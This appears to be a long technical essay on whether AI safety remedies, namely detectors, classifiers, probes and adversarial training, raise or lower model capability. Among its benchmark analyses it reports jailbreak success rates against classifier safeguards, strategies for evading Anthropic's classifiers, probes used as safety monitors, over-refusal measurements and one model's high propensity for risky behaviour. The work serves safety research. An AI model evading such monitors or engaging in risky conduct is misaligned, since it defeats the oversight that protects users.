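Language models can act as detectors too. The benchmark R-Judge gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each one was unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared R-Judge results with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for 20 models from 2024 and 2025. The Spearman correlation with MMLU scores was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to unsafe and harmless records, but 0.16 for specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly judged harmless.

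As with calibration, the answer depends on the metric. Specificity alone is a poor measure of a detector, because one with no capability could score perfectly by never raising an alarm. R-Judge's official metric has the opposite weakness. A detector could answer "unsafe" every time, again with no capability, and it would score 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 models with valid results.

The same study shows how unreliable small samples are. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models but fell to 0.16 with 20. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between specificity on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18.

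*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between the safety of models' own conduct and their LMArena Elo, a rating based on which answers people prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest propensities for risky behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet had a high rating and a much lower propensity.

A single score may not be a meaningful measure of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. One of the three was a tendency to refuse, and models with a stronger tendency also refused more harmless requests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks for the same capability ranked models consistently, but benchmarks for the same safety concept did not. One safety benchmark's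 correlation with capability is therefore a poor guide to another's, even if both are meant to measure the same concept.

### Slope and direction

Under the LessWrong post, a commenter called nostalgebraist objected that correlation misses how much a safety score changes. The paper contains a diagram that refers to both correlation and slope, but its methods section never explains the slope. For a straight-line fit,

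$$\text{slope}=\text{correlation}\times\frac{\text{spread of safety scores}}{\text{spread of capability scores}}.$$

A correlation between safety and capability scores does not show how much the safety scores vary. If the best models score 52% on a safety benchmark and the worst score 50%, the correlation could be perfect, yet nobody could advertise a more capable model as a great advance in safety, as they could if the scores ranged from 20% to 90%. nostalgebraist suggested reporting the spread directly, or else using only the slope. adamk replied that the team had focused on correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks, and agreed that the spread expressed the point more naturally. He added that where the spread is small, a targeted safety method will usually produce a disproportionately large improvement.

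The slope also matters for spillover, because comparing methods per unit of safety gained requires knowing how much capability changes for a given change in safety. A correlation of 80% doesn't provide that. But even the slope describes how safety scores differ between more and less capable models, not how applying a safety method changes capability.

Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that newer models may be more capable and may also have had more safety work, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing models with more safety interventions. adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models. He saw them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, which is a different question from whether safety research makes models more capable.

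A more basic problem is that each correlation describes a benchmark rather than a remedy, and many benchmark scores don't show whether a developer used detection or retraining. A developer could cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 10% to 1% by adding a safeguard classifier or by training the model to refuse. The benchmark score and its published correlation with capability would be the same either way, though only retraining would change the model's weights.

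### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison of the remedies would start with one base model and one kind of failure, such as giving instructions for making a nerve agent. One team would build a detector and another would retrain a copy of the model, using the same examples of the failure and similar budgets. The teams would then test both versions on attacks that neither had seen, adjusting the detector's threshold and the amount of retraining until each version prevented the same share of failures, such as nine out of ten. Without this matching, a weak remedy could appear to spare capability simply because it had hardly changed anything.

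Attackers should also get equal time to adapt to each version. A detector or retrained model that stops every old jailbreak may still fail against the first person who writes in code.

Researchers would measure general ability before and after applying each remedy, on tasks unrelated to the failure. They should test the complete system with the detector on, and include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, since both remedies can cause over-refusal. They should also include long agent tasks, where small differences in reliability add up. Giving a third copy of the model the same amount of further training on neutral data would help separate the effect of the safety examples from the effect of extra training.

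The test would need many questions. Suppose that on 10% of questions, either the original or the retrained model is right and the other is wrong. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is the typical size of the random error, is about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point gain would be indistinguishable from chance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. The detector is easier to assess because researchers can apply it to answers the base model has already given, and the share it rejects limits how far the average score can move.

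Researchers should run the detector twice, once replacing each blocked answer with a refusal and once having the model try again, because only trying again has much chance of improving ordinary work. They would also have to repeat the experiment with other models and other failures, including some that are failures of both safety and competence, such as deleting the wrong files.

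## Do detectors change what a model can do?

Published experiments do not meet that test, but many add a detector to a model and measure some aspect of ordinary performance. The model's own answers stay the same, but the system around it refuses some harmless requests, which makes it slightly less useful. Few of these experiments check whether a detector could also make the system more useful.

### Reading a warning from an existing classifier

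The simplest anomaly detector relies on the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured this confidence as the highest probability the classifier gives to any class, and used it to flag wrong answers and unfamiliar pictures in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Researchers call this score the maximum softmax probability, because softmax is the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. The detector can't affect the classifier's accuracy, because it only reads a number that the classifier has already computed.

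A classifier's highest probability is unreliable if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, this score averaged 91%. But it was usually even higher for real digits, so it separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 96% for detecting unfamiliar images and 93% for telling the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the score as a general-purpose baseline that was still hard to beat five years later.

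Spotting wrong answers could in principle make a system more capable by letting it ask for a second opinion on doubtful pictures, but this would be inefficient. The CIFAR-10 classifier got only 5% of its test pictures wrong. Averaged across the possible thresholds, 43% of the flagged answers were errors, so on average more than half of the second opinions would concern answers that were already right.

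### Training on outliers

Outlier Exposure tries to improve detection by changing the classifier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers on two sets of pictures at once. One set contained labelled pictures of the familiar classes. The other contained pictures of unrelated things, and training pushed the classifier to give every class the same probability for these. For a classifier $f$, training minimises

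$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[H(U;f(x'))\big],$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The second term, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the classifier's probabilities match the uniform distribution $U$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count, and the team chose it so that accuracy would hardly change.

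Detection improved a lot, even for kinds of anomaly absent from training. The AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 92.2% for the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. Detection also improved for text classifiers, rising from 61.6% to 89.3% for one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

The effect on accuracy depended on when the outliers were added to training. A CIFAR-10 classifier with normal training had an error rate of 5.16%. Fine-tuning it with outliers raised the error rate slightly, to 5.27%. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch with the outliers included, the error rate was 4.26%, or about 90 fewer mistakes on a test set of 10,000 pictures. So a technique for detecting anomalies made the classifier better at classifying ordinary pictures, which is a direct effect in the sense used here. But extra pictures of any kind might have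 helped, and the experiment had no control classifier trained on extra pictures without the outlier objective.

These error rates don't measure what happens when a system acts on the detector's warnings. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of anomalies, and the system refuses to label whatever is flagged. With the maximum softmax probability, the CIFAR-10 system would refuse 34.9% of ordinary pictures, so it could label at most 65.1% of them correctly, even though its classifier is about 95% accurate. After fine-tuning with outliers, it would refuse only 9.5% and could label up to 90.5% correctly. The fine-tuned classifier makes slightly more mistakes, but the complete system is much more useful while catching the same share of anomalies. A developer could get most of this benefit without changing the original classifier by using the fine-tuned copy only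 to flag anomalies, though this would mean running two networks.

### Fixed and retrained classifiers side by side

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on the same four datasets. Some are post-hoc, meaning they compute an anomaly score from a finished classifier. Others retrain the classifier so that anomalies stand out more. The following results, in percentages, are for ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset, with hard anomalies from classes that detectors tend to confuse with the familiar ones.

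| Method | Changes the weights? | AUROC, hard anomalies | AUROC, easy anomalies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 76.02 | 85.23 | 76.18 |
| ASH | No | 78.17 | 95.74 | 76.18 |
| RotPred | Yes | 76.52 | 90.00 | 76.55 |
| LogitNorm | Yes | 74.62 | 91.54 | 76.45 |
| MOS | Yes | 72.85 | 82.75 | 72.81 |
| AugMix, then ASH | Yes | 82.16 | 96.05 | 77.63 |

ASH simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score. This doesn't change accuracy as long as the network still predicts labels from the original activations. RotPred also trains the network to predict how far a picture has been rotated, LogitNorm limits the size of the network's raw outputs during training, and MOS sorts the classes into groups.

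Every post-hoc method keeps the original classifier's accuracy. Six methods in the main comparison retrained the classifier and had an accuracy figure for ImageNet-1K. Four of them lowered its accuracy and two raised it, by 0.37 and 0.27 points. Such small gains may not mean much, because the team had only one run per method on this dataset. Also, where no finished network was available, they trained the standard classifier for 30 more passes through the data, which might have raised accuracy by itself.

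Zhang and colleagues conclude that most retraining methods lower accuracy by less than a point. That somewhat understates the losses on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, where all 12 methods with an accuracy figure lowered accuracy. Seven lowered it by more than a point, and the worst by almost 16. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by between 0.4 and 0.6 points on each of the three datasets where they tried it, so the improvement from training with outliers from scratch did not recur, though the networks and outliers were different.

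In this benchmark, retraining a classifier to detect anomalies usually made it less capable. That is a reason to prefer a detector that leaves the classifier alone if the goal is to avoid any change in capability, but not if the goal is to minimise the total gain.

Post-hoc methods, which leave the classifier unchanged, detected anomalies best on ImageNet-1K. Retraining worked better on the small CIFAR datasets. With hard anomalies on CIFAR-10, for example, Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 94.82%, compared with 90.64% for the best post-hoc method.

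The best result in the table combines ASH, a post-hoc detector, with a classifier trained using AugMix. AugMix trains a network on blends of distorted copies of each picture. Researchers developed it to help classifiers cope with unusual-looking images, and on ImageNet-1K it also raised ordinary accuracy by 1.45 points. That gain came entirely from retraining for robustness, though ASH benefited from it.

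All of these accuracy figures describe the classifier with the detector switched off. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether detectors flag familiar things that only look different, such as a blurred photograph or a drawing of a dog. When they added such pictures to the ordinary ones, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability for hard anomalies fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other methods lost more than 10 points. They point out that a system normally withholds its answer when the detector flags a picture. A detector like this would make the system withhold answers for many pictures that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

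### Redwood's story filter

Redwood Research's experiment with short stories is more informative on this point because Ziegler and colleagues measured the quality of the text that passed the filter. They generated text with GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction. The detector was a separate language model, DeBERTa, trained on 166,210 excerpts that contractors had labelled by whether anyone was injured in the last sentence. If the contractors weren't sure, the team counted the sentence as describing an injury.

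Over the three rounds of adversarial training, the team replaced 18,910 ordinary excerpts with ones designed to fool the classifier. The amount of training data stayed the same, so any change in the classifier came from the kind of examples it was trained on.

They then tested the filter on 100,033 ordinary continuations, of which 2,447 described an injury. It missed two of these before adversarial training and two afterwards. Without a filter, about one continuation in 41 described an injury, compared with about one in 37,000 of those the final filter accepted. Adversarial training had no visible effect on this rate, but with only two misses beforehand, the test could hardly have shown an improvement. The training did roughly double the time contractors needed to find new failures.

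The filter missed so little because the team set a very low threshold for rejection. It rejected any sentence that scored above 0.18%, on a scale where 100% means a certain injury. As a result, it also rejected 25.5% of harmless sentences before adversarial training and 24.5% afterwards.

With so many rejections, the bound on the average score is about 26 percentage points, which is too loose to be much use. The measured change was far smaller. The quality score mentioned earlier was 49.4%, where 50% means no difference. It came from comparisons on 5,000 prompts and had a margin of error of 0.7 points. The filter without adversarial training scored 49.3%. If the filter rejects about a quarter of first attempts and the average falls by 0.6 points, the replacements must have been only about two points worse than the sentences they replaced. Given the margin of error, they may have been no worse.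 Some of the drop may come from the scoring rule, which counted a prompt as a loss if the generator failed 100 times in a row.

Retrying reduced quality so little because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. For example, a knight who doesn't stab the dragon can talk to it. A filter that rejected a quarter of the correct answers to a maths problem would do more damage, since the model might not produce another correct answer. Retrying also takes more computation. The overall rejection rate was 50–60%, so each accepted sentence took a little over two attempts on average. That rate is higher than a quarter presumably because violent scenes used up many attempts.

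### Refusals at Anthropic

A chatbot with a classifier that looks for weapons recipes usually doesn't try again after a rejection, and the user sees a refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation of Anthropic's system. They wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then trained one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the chatbot's answers.

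Their early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because they had put robustness first. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate mentioned earlier by running the classifiers in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. They compare this with the 0.38%, but the two figures come from different classifiers, models and traffic. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. So most of the apparent drop from 0.38% to 0.05% probably has little to do with the new design.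 Its clearer advantages are that it uses less compute and resists attacks better.

The rejection rate limits how much a detector can change an average score. The increase in refusals can be used instead of the rejection rate, because replacing one refusal with another doesn't change the score. On Claude.ai traffic, the prototype could have changed the average by at most 44 points, the improved version by 1.74 and the chemical weapons version by 0.38. The limit for the newest system is 0.05 points, or one answer in 2,000. If a refusal scores no better than the answer it replaces, the average can't rise.

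The refusal rate on ordinary traffic is also the most that the classifiers could be blocking by mistake, because some of the blocked requests may really have been dangerous. But the mistakes are unlikely to be evenly spread. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more for questions about chemistry. When they set the thresholds, they allowed up to 5% more refusals on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. If 1% of traffic were about chemistry and every mistaken refusal fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would leave one chemistry question in 20 unanswered. A chemistry teacher might then find the chatbot noticeably less capable, even though most users would never notice the classifiers.

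The classifiers that caused these refusals also made the system much safer. Sharma and colleagues tested several versions of the system on a random sample of the prompts people had written to try to break the prototype. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% of the time against one trained to be harmless. Giving the second model a classifier that checks requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding another that checks answers cut it to 0.5%.

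That large improvement shows what the classifiers added to the training Claude already had, but it doesn't establish that detection works better than retraining. Harmlessness training covers everything from insults to fraud, whereas Anthropic built the classifiers for a few kinds of weapon. The company did not put the same effort into retraining the model against these particular prompts.

Even when an attack gets past a detector, the effort to evade it can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues took two strategies meant to evade the older classifiers and applied them to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it answered only 32.3% correctly under one strategy and 49% under the other. The strategies lowered its accuracy without changing its weights. The gap between the two results suggests that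 some future attack might reduce accuracy much less.

### The computing bill

Classifiers also use computing power that the model could have spent on its answers, and refusal rates don't measure this loss. The version for chemical weapons added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. On a fixed budget, that leaves about 81% of the computing power for the model, which could mean a smaller model, less reasoning or fewer users.

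The newer system largely removes this cost by starting with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. In the December trial, the probe checked all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the two classified those exchanges together. The complete system had 3.5% of the overhead of the older design. If the older design still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

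About one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on ended in a refusal. The rest went through unchanged, so the rejection rate in the bound is 0.05% rather than 5.5%. The probe by itself was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, but this arrangement lets the developer use a detector that needs little compute and raises many false alarms without refusing a request each time.

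In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe with a small classifier therefore worked better than averaging two classifiers. A detector can improve considerably by using what the policy already computes, without improving the policy itself.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes how probes began as a way to study what a fixed model represents and became safety monitors that often run faster and use less compute than classifiers that read text.

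### Can a warning lead to a better answer?

The Anthropic experiments mainly measure refusals, compute use and resistance to attack. These measures suit a weapons filter, but they don't show what would happen if the same kind of detector were used to find ordinary mistakes and the system did something more helpful than refuse.

Suppose the detector flags 20% of a model's answers and half of the flagged answers are wrong. If the system replaces all the flagged answers with ones that are right 70% of the time, the earlier formula for the change in an average gives an overall accuracy gain of $0.2\times(0.7-0.5)$, or four percentage points. If the replacements are right only 50% of the time, the system gains nothing, however well the detector separates good answers from bad. So besides a good detector, the system needs a way to produce better answers to the questions that are hard for the model.

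*Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), then tried to correct the model by activation steering, which adjusts its internal activations as it runs. The steering failed in all seven models. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the confidence of the model's own output detected hallucinations as well as the probes or better, much like the maximum softmax probability in image classifiers.

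A probe has the advantage of giving a warning before the model writes its first word. *Detection Without Correction* suggests using this warning to make the system look up relevant documents before it answers. This could well improve accuracy, because the documents might contain the fact the model lacks, whereas a second attempt would rely on the same faulty memory. But the paper does not measure how many more questions the system would answer correctly.

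The evidence is thinnest for agents, where the potential gain is largest. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a chatbot with a fixed set of questions and that their classifiers might perform differently elsewhere. Among the experiments described here, only Redwood's replaced rejected outputs with fresh attempts and then measured quality, and its task was to write a single sentence. In a long task, a detector might reject a step that the agent needed or one that would have ruined the next hundred, and we can't tell from refusal rates in chat traffic which is more common.

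## Does retraining for the worst case make models more capable?

Retraining a model changes its answers, so its ordinary performance can rise or fall. Adversarial training has usually made image classifiers less accurate, though a few variants made them more accurate. It has often helped language models a little. For chatbots, the effect depends largely on which answers the training rewards.

### Training against an attacker

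Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe adversarial training as a contest. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attacker has altered each picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

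For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker searches a set $S$ of permitted changes for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, a change people can hardly see. The training step then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered picture.

The attacker can't try every change, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst one with projected gradient descent. They calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, move every value a small step in that direction, and bring back any value that has left the permitted range. On CIFAR-10, they take seven steps per picture. Each step requires another pass through the network, so training takes several times as much computation.

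Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell even though leaving the picture alone is one of the permitted changes, so a network that withstands every attack on a picture must also classify the original correctly. The benefit was 45.8% accuracy under the most effective attack tested.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, varied how much an attacker could alter each picture. Their CIFAR-10 network was 92.20% accurate on unaltered pictures after ordinary training.

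| Permitted change (out of 255) | Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, under attack | Ordinary training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The larger the changes the network was trained to withstand, the less accurate it became on unaltered pictures. Training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered pictures recovered some of that accuracy. With a permitted change of 8, the network trained on the mix got 84.72% of unaltered pictures right, but only 37.56% under attack.

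### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with an imaginary task. A classifier is given one clue that is right 95% of the time and a very large number of weak clues, each barely better than a coin toss. The average of the weak clues gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on them. But an attacker can make that average wrong more than 99% of the time by shifting every weak clue slightly, while a shift that small can't reverse the strong clue.

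They prove that there is no way around this. If the strong clue is right with probability $p$ and a classifier makes errors on a share $e$ of ordinary cases, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

With $p$ at 95%, a classifier that gets 99% of ordinary cases right can get at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% right with or without an attack. Robustness therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about four points, and more training data wouldn't close that gap, because the weak clues are both useful and easy to manipulate.

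A second account, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, splits the error rate under attack into two parts:

$$\text{error under attack}=\text{ordinary error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Boundary error comes from pictures that the classifier gets right until an attacker alters them enough to cross the line between two classes. In the last row of the table, adversarial training raised the ordinary error from 7.8% to 20.4% and cut the boundary error from 92.2% to 37.6%. That is a good trade for someone who expects attacks, but it makes the classifier less accurate on pictures that haven't been attacked.

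However, Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training made classifiers more accurate when there were only a few training pictures, especially for handwritten digits. The altered pictures worked like extra data and made the network less likely to learn patterns that appeared only by chance in a small sample. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. With the full set of digits, training against very weak attacks still raised accuracy from 99.31% to 99.43%, but that is a difference of only 12 pictures in a test of 10,000 and could easily be chance.

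The accuracy a classifier loses when it is made robust is sometimes called a robustness tax. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the tax at about four years of progress. DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, was 84% accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Undefended classifiers had reached that accuracy in 2018, and by 2022 the best of them had reached 91%.

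But retraining doesn't cause all of this loss of accuracy. DensePure and a similar defence, DiffPure, use a separate network to clean up each picture before it reaches the classifier. On a set of celebrity faces, DiffPure lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 99.43% to 94%. Such a system can leave the classifier's weights unchanged, but it alters every input instead of flagging a few, so it isn't a detector and the rejection-rate bound doesn't apply to it.

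### Adversarial pictures as extra data

The loss of accuracy is not inevitable on real pictures. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial training to make classifiers more accurate on ImageNet. Their method, AdvProp, trains on each picture twice, once unaltered and once after an attack, and minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

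Earlier researchers had tried this mixture and usually lost accuracy. Xie and colleagues blamed batch normalisation, a step that many image networks repeat throughout their layers. It rescales each internal value $h$ to

$$\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value across a batch of pictures, and training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Attacked pictures produce different means and spreads from ordinary ones, even though people can barely see the difference. If a batch contains both kinds, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe a blend that fits neither. AdvProp therefore keeps one set of normalisation values for unaltered pictures and another for attacked ones, while the two share all the other weights. After training, the developer throws away the second set.

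AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then among the best image classifiers, from 84.5% to 85.2%. A larger network trained the same way reached 85.5%, slightly beating a model that had more than nine times as many parameters and was trained on 3.5 billion extra pictures from Instagram. On ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs, EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

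EfficientNets larger than B4 gained at least 0.6 points, while those smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4. Small networks did better when trained against weak attacks, and large ones when trained against strong attacks. Mądry and colleagues had seen an extreme case of this with handwritten digits, where very small networks trained against a strong attacker gave the same answer for every picture. A larger network can learn to handle attacked pictures while losing less accuracy on ordinary ones.

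Mixed training sometimes produced most of the gain without separate normalisation. On ResNet-152, an older design, mixed training with shared normalisation lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8. But on EfficientNet-B7, mixed training with shared normalisation reached 85.1%, only 0.1 points less than AdvProp. Xie and colleagues credit the stronger network and the gentler attack, which could change each colour value by up to 4, where some earlier experiments had allowed up to 16. Training only on attacked pictures still lowered the accuracy of the medium-sized EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%.

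AdvProp may not show that work on robustness makes models more capable. Xie and colleagues say that they turned from defence to accuracy, and they measured performance on corrupted, stylised and difficult pictures but not under deliberate attack. AdvProp's separate normalisation values for ordinary and attacked pictures also make it hard for one model to gain both accuracy and resistance to attack. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) and *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) both point out that the system has no way to identify which kind of picture it has received, so it can't choose the right set of values. Using the values for attacked pictures all the time would cut EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 85.2% to 83.3%. A reliable detector of attacked pictures could choose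 between the two sets, but it would have to be built separately.

So AdvProp is better evidence of reuse than of a direct effect. A few months earlier, in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) had studied how to make ImageNet classifiers withstand attacks. They found that removing unaltered pictures from the training mixture increased robustness by 18.3%. They concluded that altered and unaltered pictures behave like separate domains, and gave each its own normalisation to increase robustness further. For AdvProp, Xie, Yuille and new co-authors used the same idea to raise ordinary accuracy. Anyone who measured only the accuracy of the earlier, robust networks would have missed this spillover.

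It's harder to say how much AdvProp added to what would have happened anyway. With a basic training recipe, AdvProp improved EfficientNet-B7 by 0.9 points, an established set of automatic distortions called AutoAugment improved it by 0.5, and both together improved it by 1.2, so their benefits overlap somewhat. AdvProp also takes much more computation. With a five-step attack, the network processes each picture about seven times per round instead of once, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that performance falls severely when researchers shorten the training to compensate. Some of that extra computation could have gone into a larger network or longer ordinary training.

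### Less accurate, but a better starting point

A classifier can become worse at its original task and still be more useful for other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) took networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures and adapted them to 12 other image collections, including aircraft, food and flowers. Developers adapt existing networks when they have too little data or computing power to train new ones from scratch. Some of the networks in the study had undergone adversarial training, which made them less accurate on ImageNet.

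Salman and colleagues first left the network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its internal features. Robust networks did at least as well as standard ones on all 12 datasets, with an average advantage of about five points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 81.16% with robust features and 60.08% with standard ones. When they retrained the whole network for each new task, the average advantage shrank to 0.75 points, ranging from practically zero for aircraft, cars and pets to 3.0 points on CIFAR-100. Robust networks also made better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects in a scene.

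Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help with new tasks, but that adversarial training increases robustness while reducing accuracy. To test this, they gave networks of several designs the same strong adversarial training, and the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. Robustness may help because a network that ignores tiny changes in the pixels has to rely on larger features, such as shapes, which are more likely to be useful for other pictures. The researchers regard the explanation as an open problem.

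The best strength of adversarial training also varied by dataset. Strong training was best for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while most other datasets needed an attack about a tenth as strong. CIFAR images are tiny, so each original pixel covers many pixels after enlargement, and the network can ignore fine detail. When the team shrank the other datasets' images to the same size, the results followed similar curves. Choosing the best strength for each dataset favours the robust networks a little, although the team guarded against lucky runs by using one set of runs to choose the strength and another to measure performance.

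These results show a problem with the usual way of measuring spillover. Comparing ImageNet accuracy before and after adversarial training would show a loss of capability. But the networks' features transferred better to new tasks, and such transfer is at least as close to general capability as accuracy on 1,000 fixed classes. This gain comes from networks trained to resist attacks, so unlike AdvProp's, it is a direct effect of robustness training. The gain is large when developers keep the network fixed, but most of it disappears when they retrain the whole network, which usually works better anyway.

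### Nudging the meaning of words

An attacker can't change a word by 1% the way they can brighten a pixel by 1%. But language models turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers can alter those numbers slightly. The altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real text, so nobody could send it to a chatbot, but a model can still learn from it.

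*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial training while fine-tuning two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The method searches for a small change $\delta$ to a sentence's embeddings $X$ that makes the model's answer to $X+\delta$ as wrong as possible. It takes several steps towards the worst $\delta$, as in projected gradient descent, but also computes at each step how the weights should change. It then averages these changes into a single update. The model in effect trains on several altered versions of each sentence with the computation needed for one attack.

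FreeLB raised the smaller version of BERT's score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the large version of RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. Like Xie and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues say they set the security benefits aside to study ordinary performance.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, don't ask whether the altered sentence makes the model wrong, only whether it changes the model's answer. They add this penalty to the ordinary loss:

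$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

Here, $x_i$ is the embedding of a training sentence, $\tilde x_i$ is a slightly altered version, and $f$ gives the model's probabilities for each answer. The function $\ell$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, using the KL divergence in both directions. The penalty makes the model smooth, meaning that small changes to the input change its answer only slightly. A large model can fit a small training set by drawing a jagged boundary around individual examples, which rarely works for new ones.

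SMART also penalises updates that move the model's answers too far from its recent ones. Jiang and colleagues intend this to preserve what the model learned from its original training on large amounts of text. Some of SMART's benefit may therefore come from restraining the fine-tuning rather than from preparing the model for an attacker.

If these methods help by preventing models from fitting small datasets too closely, the gains should be largest where data is scarce. The following are point gains from development tests for individual GLUE tasks, with training set sizes rounded.

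| Task | Training examples | SMART on BERT | FreeLB on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 108,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
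| Are two questions the same? (QQP) | 364,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 393,000 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

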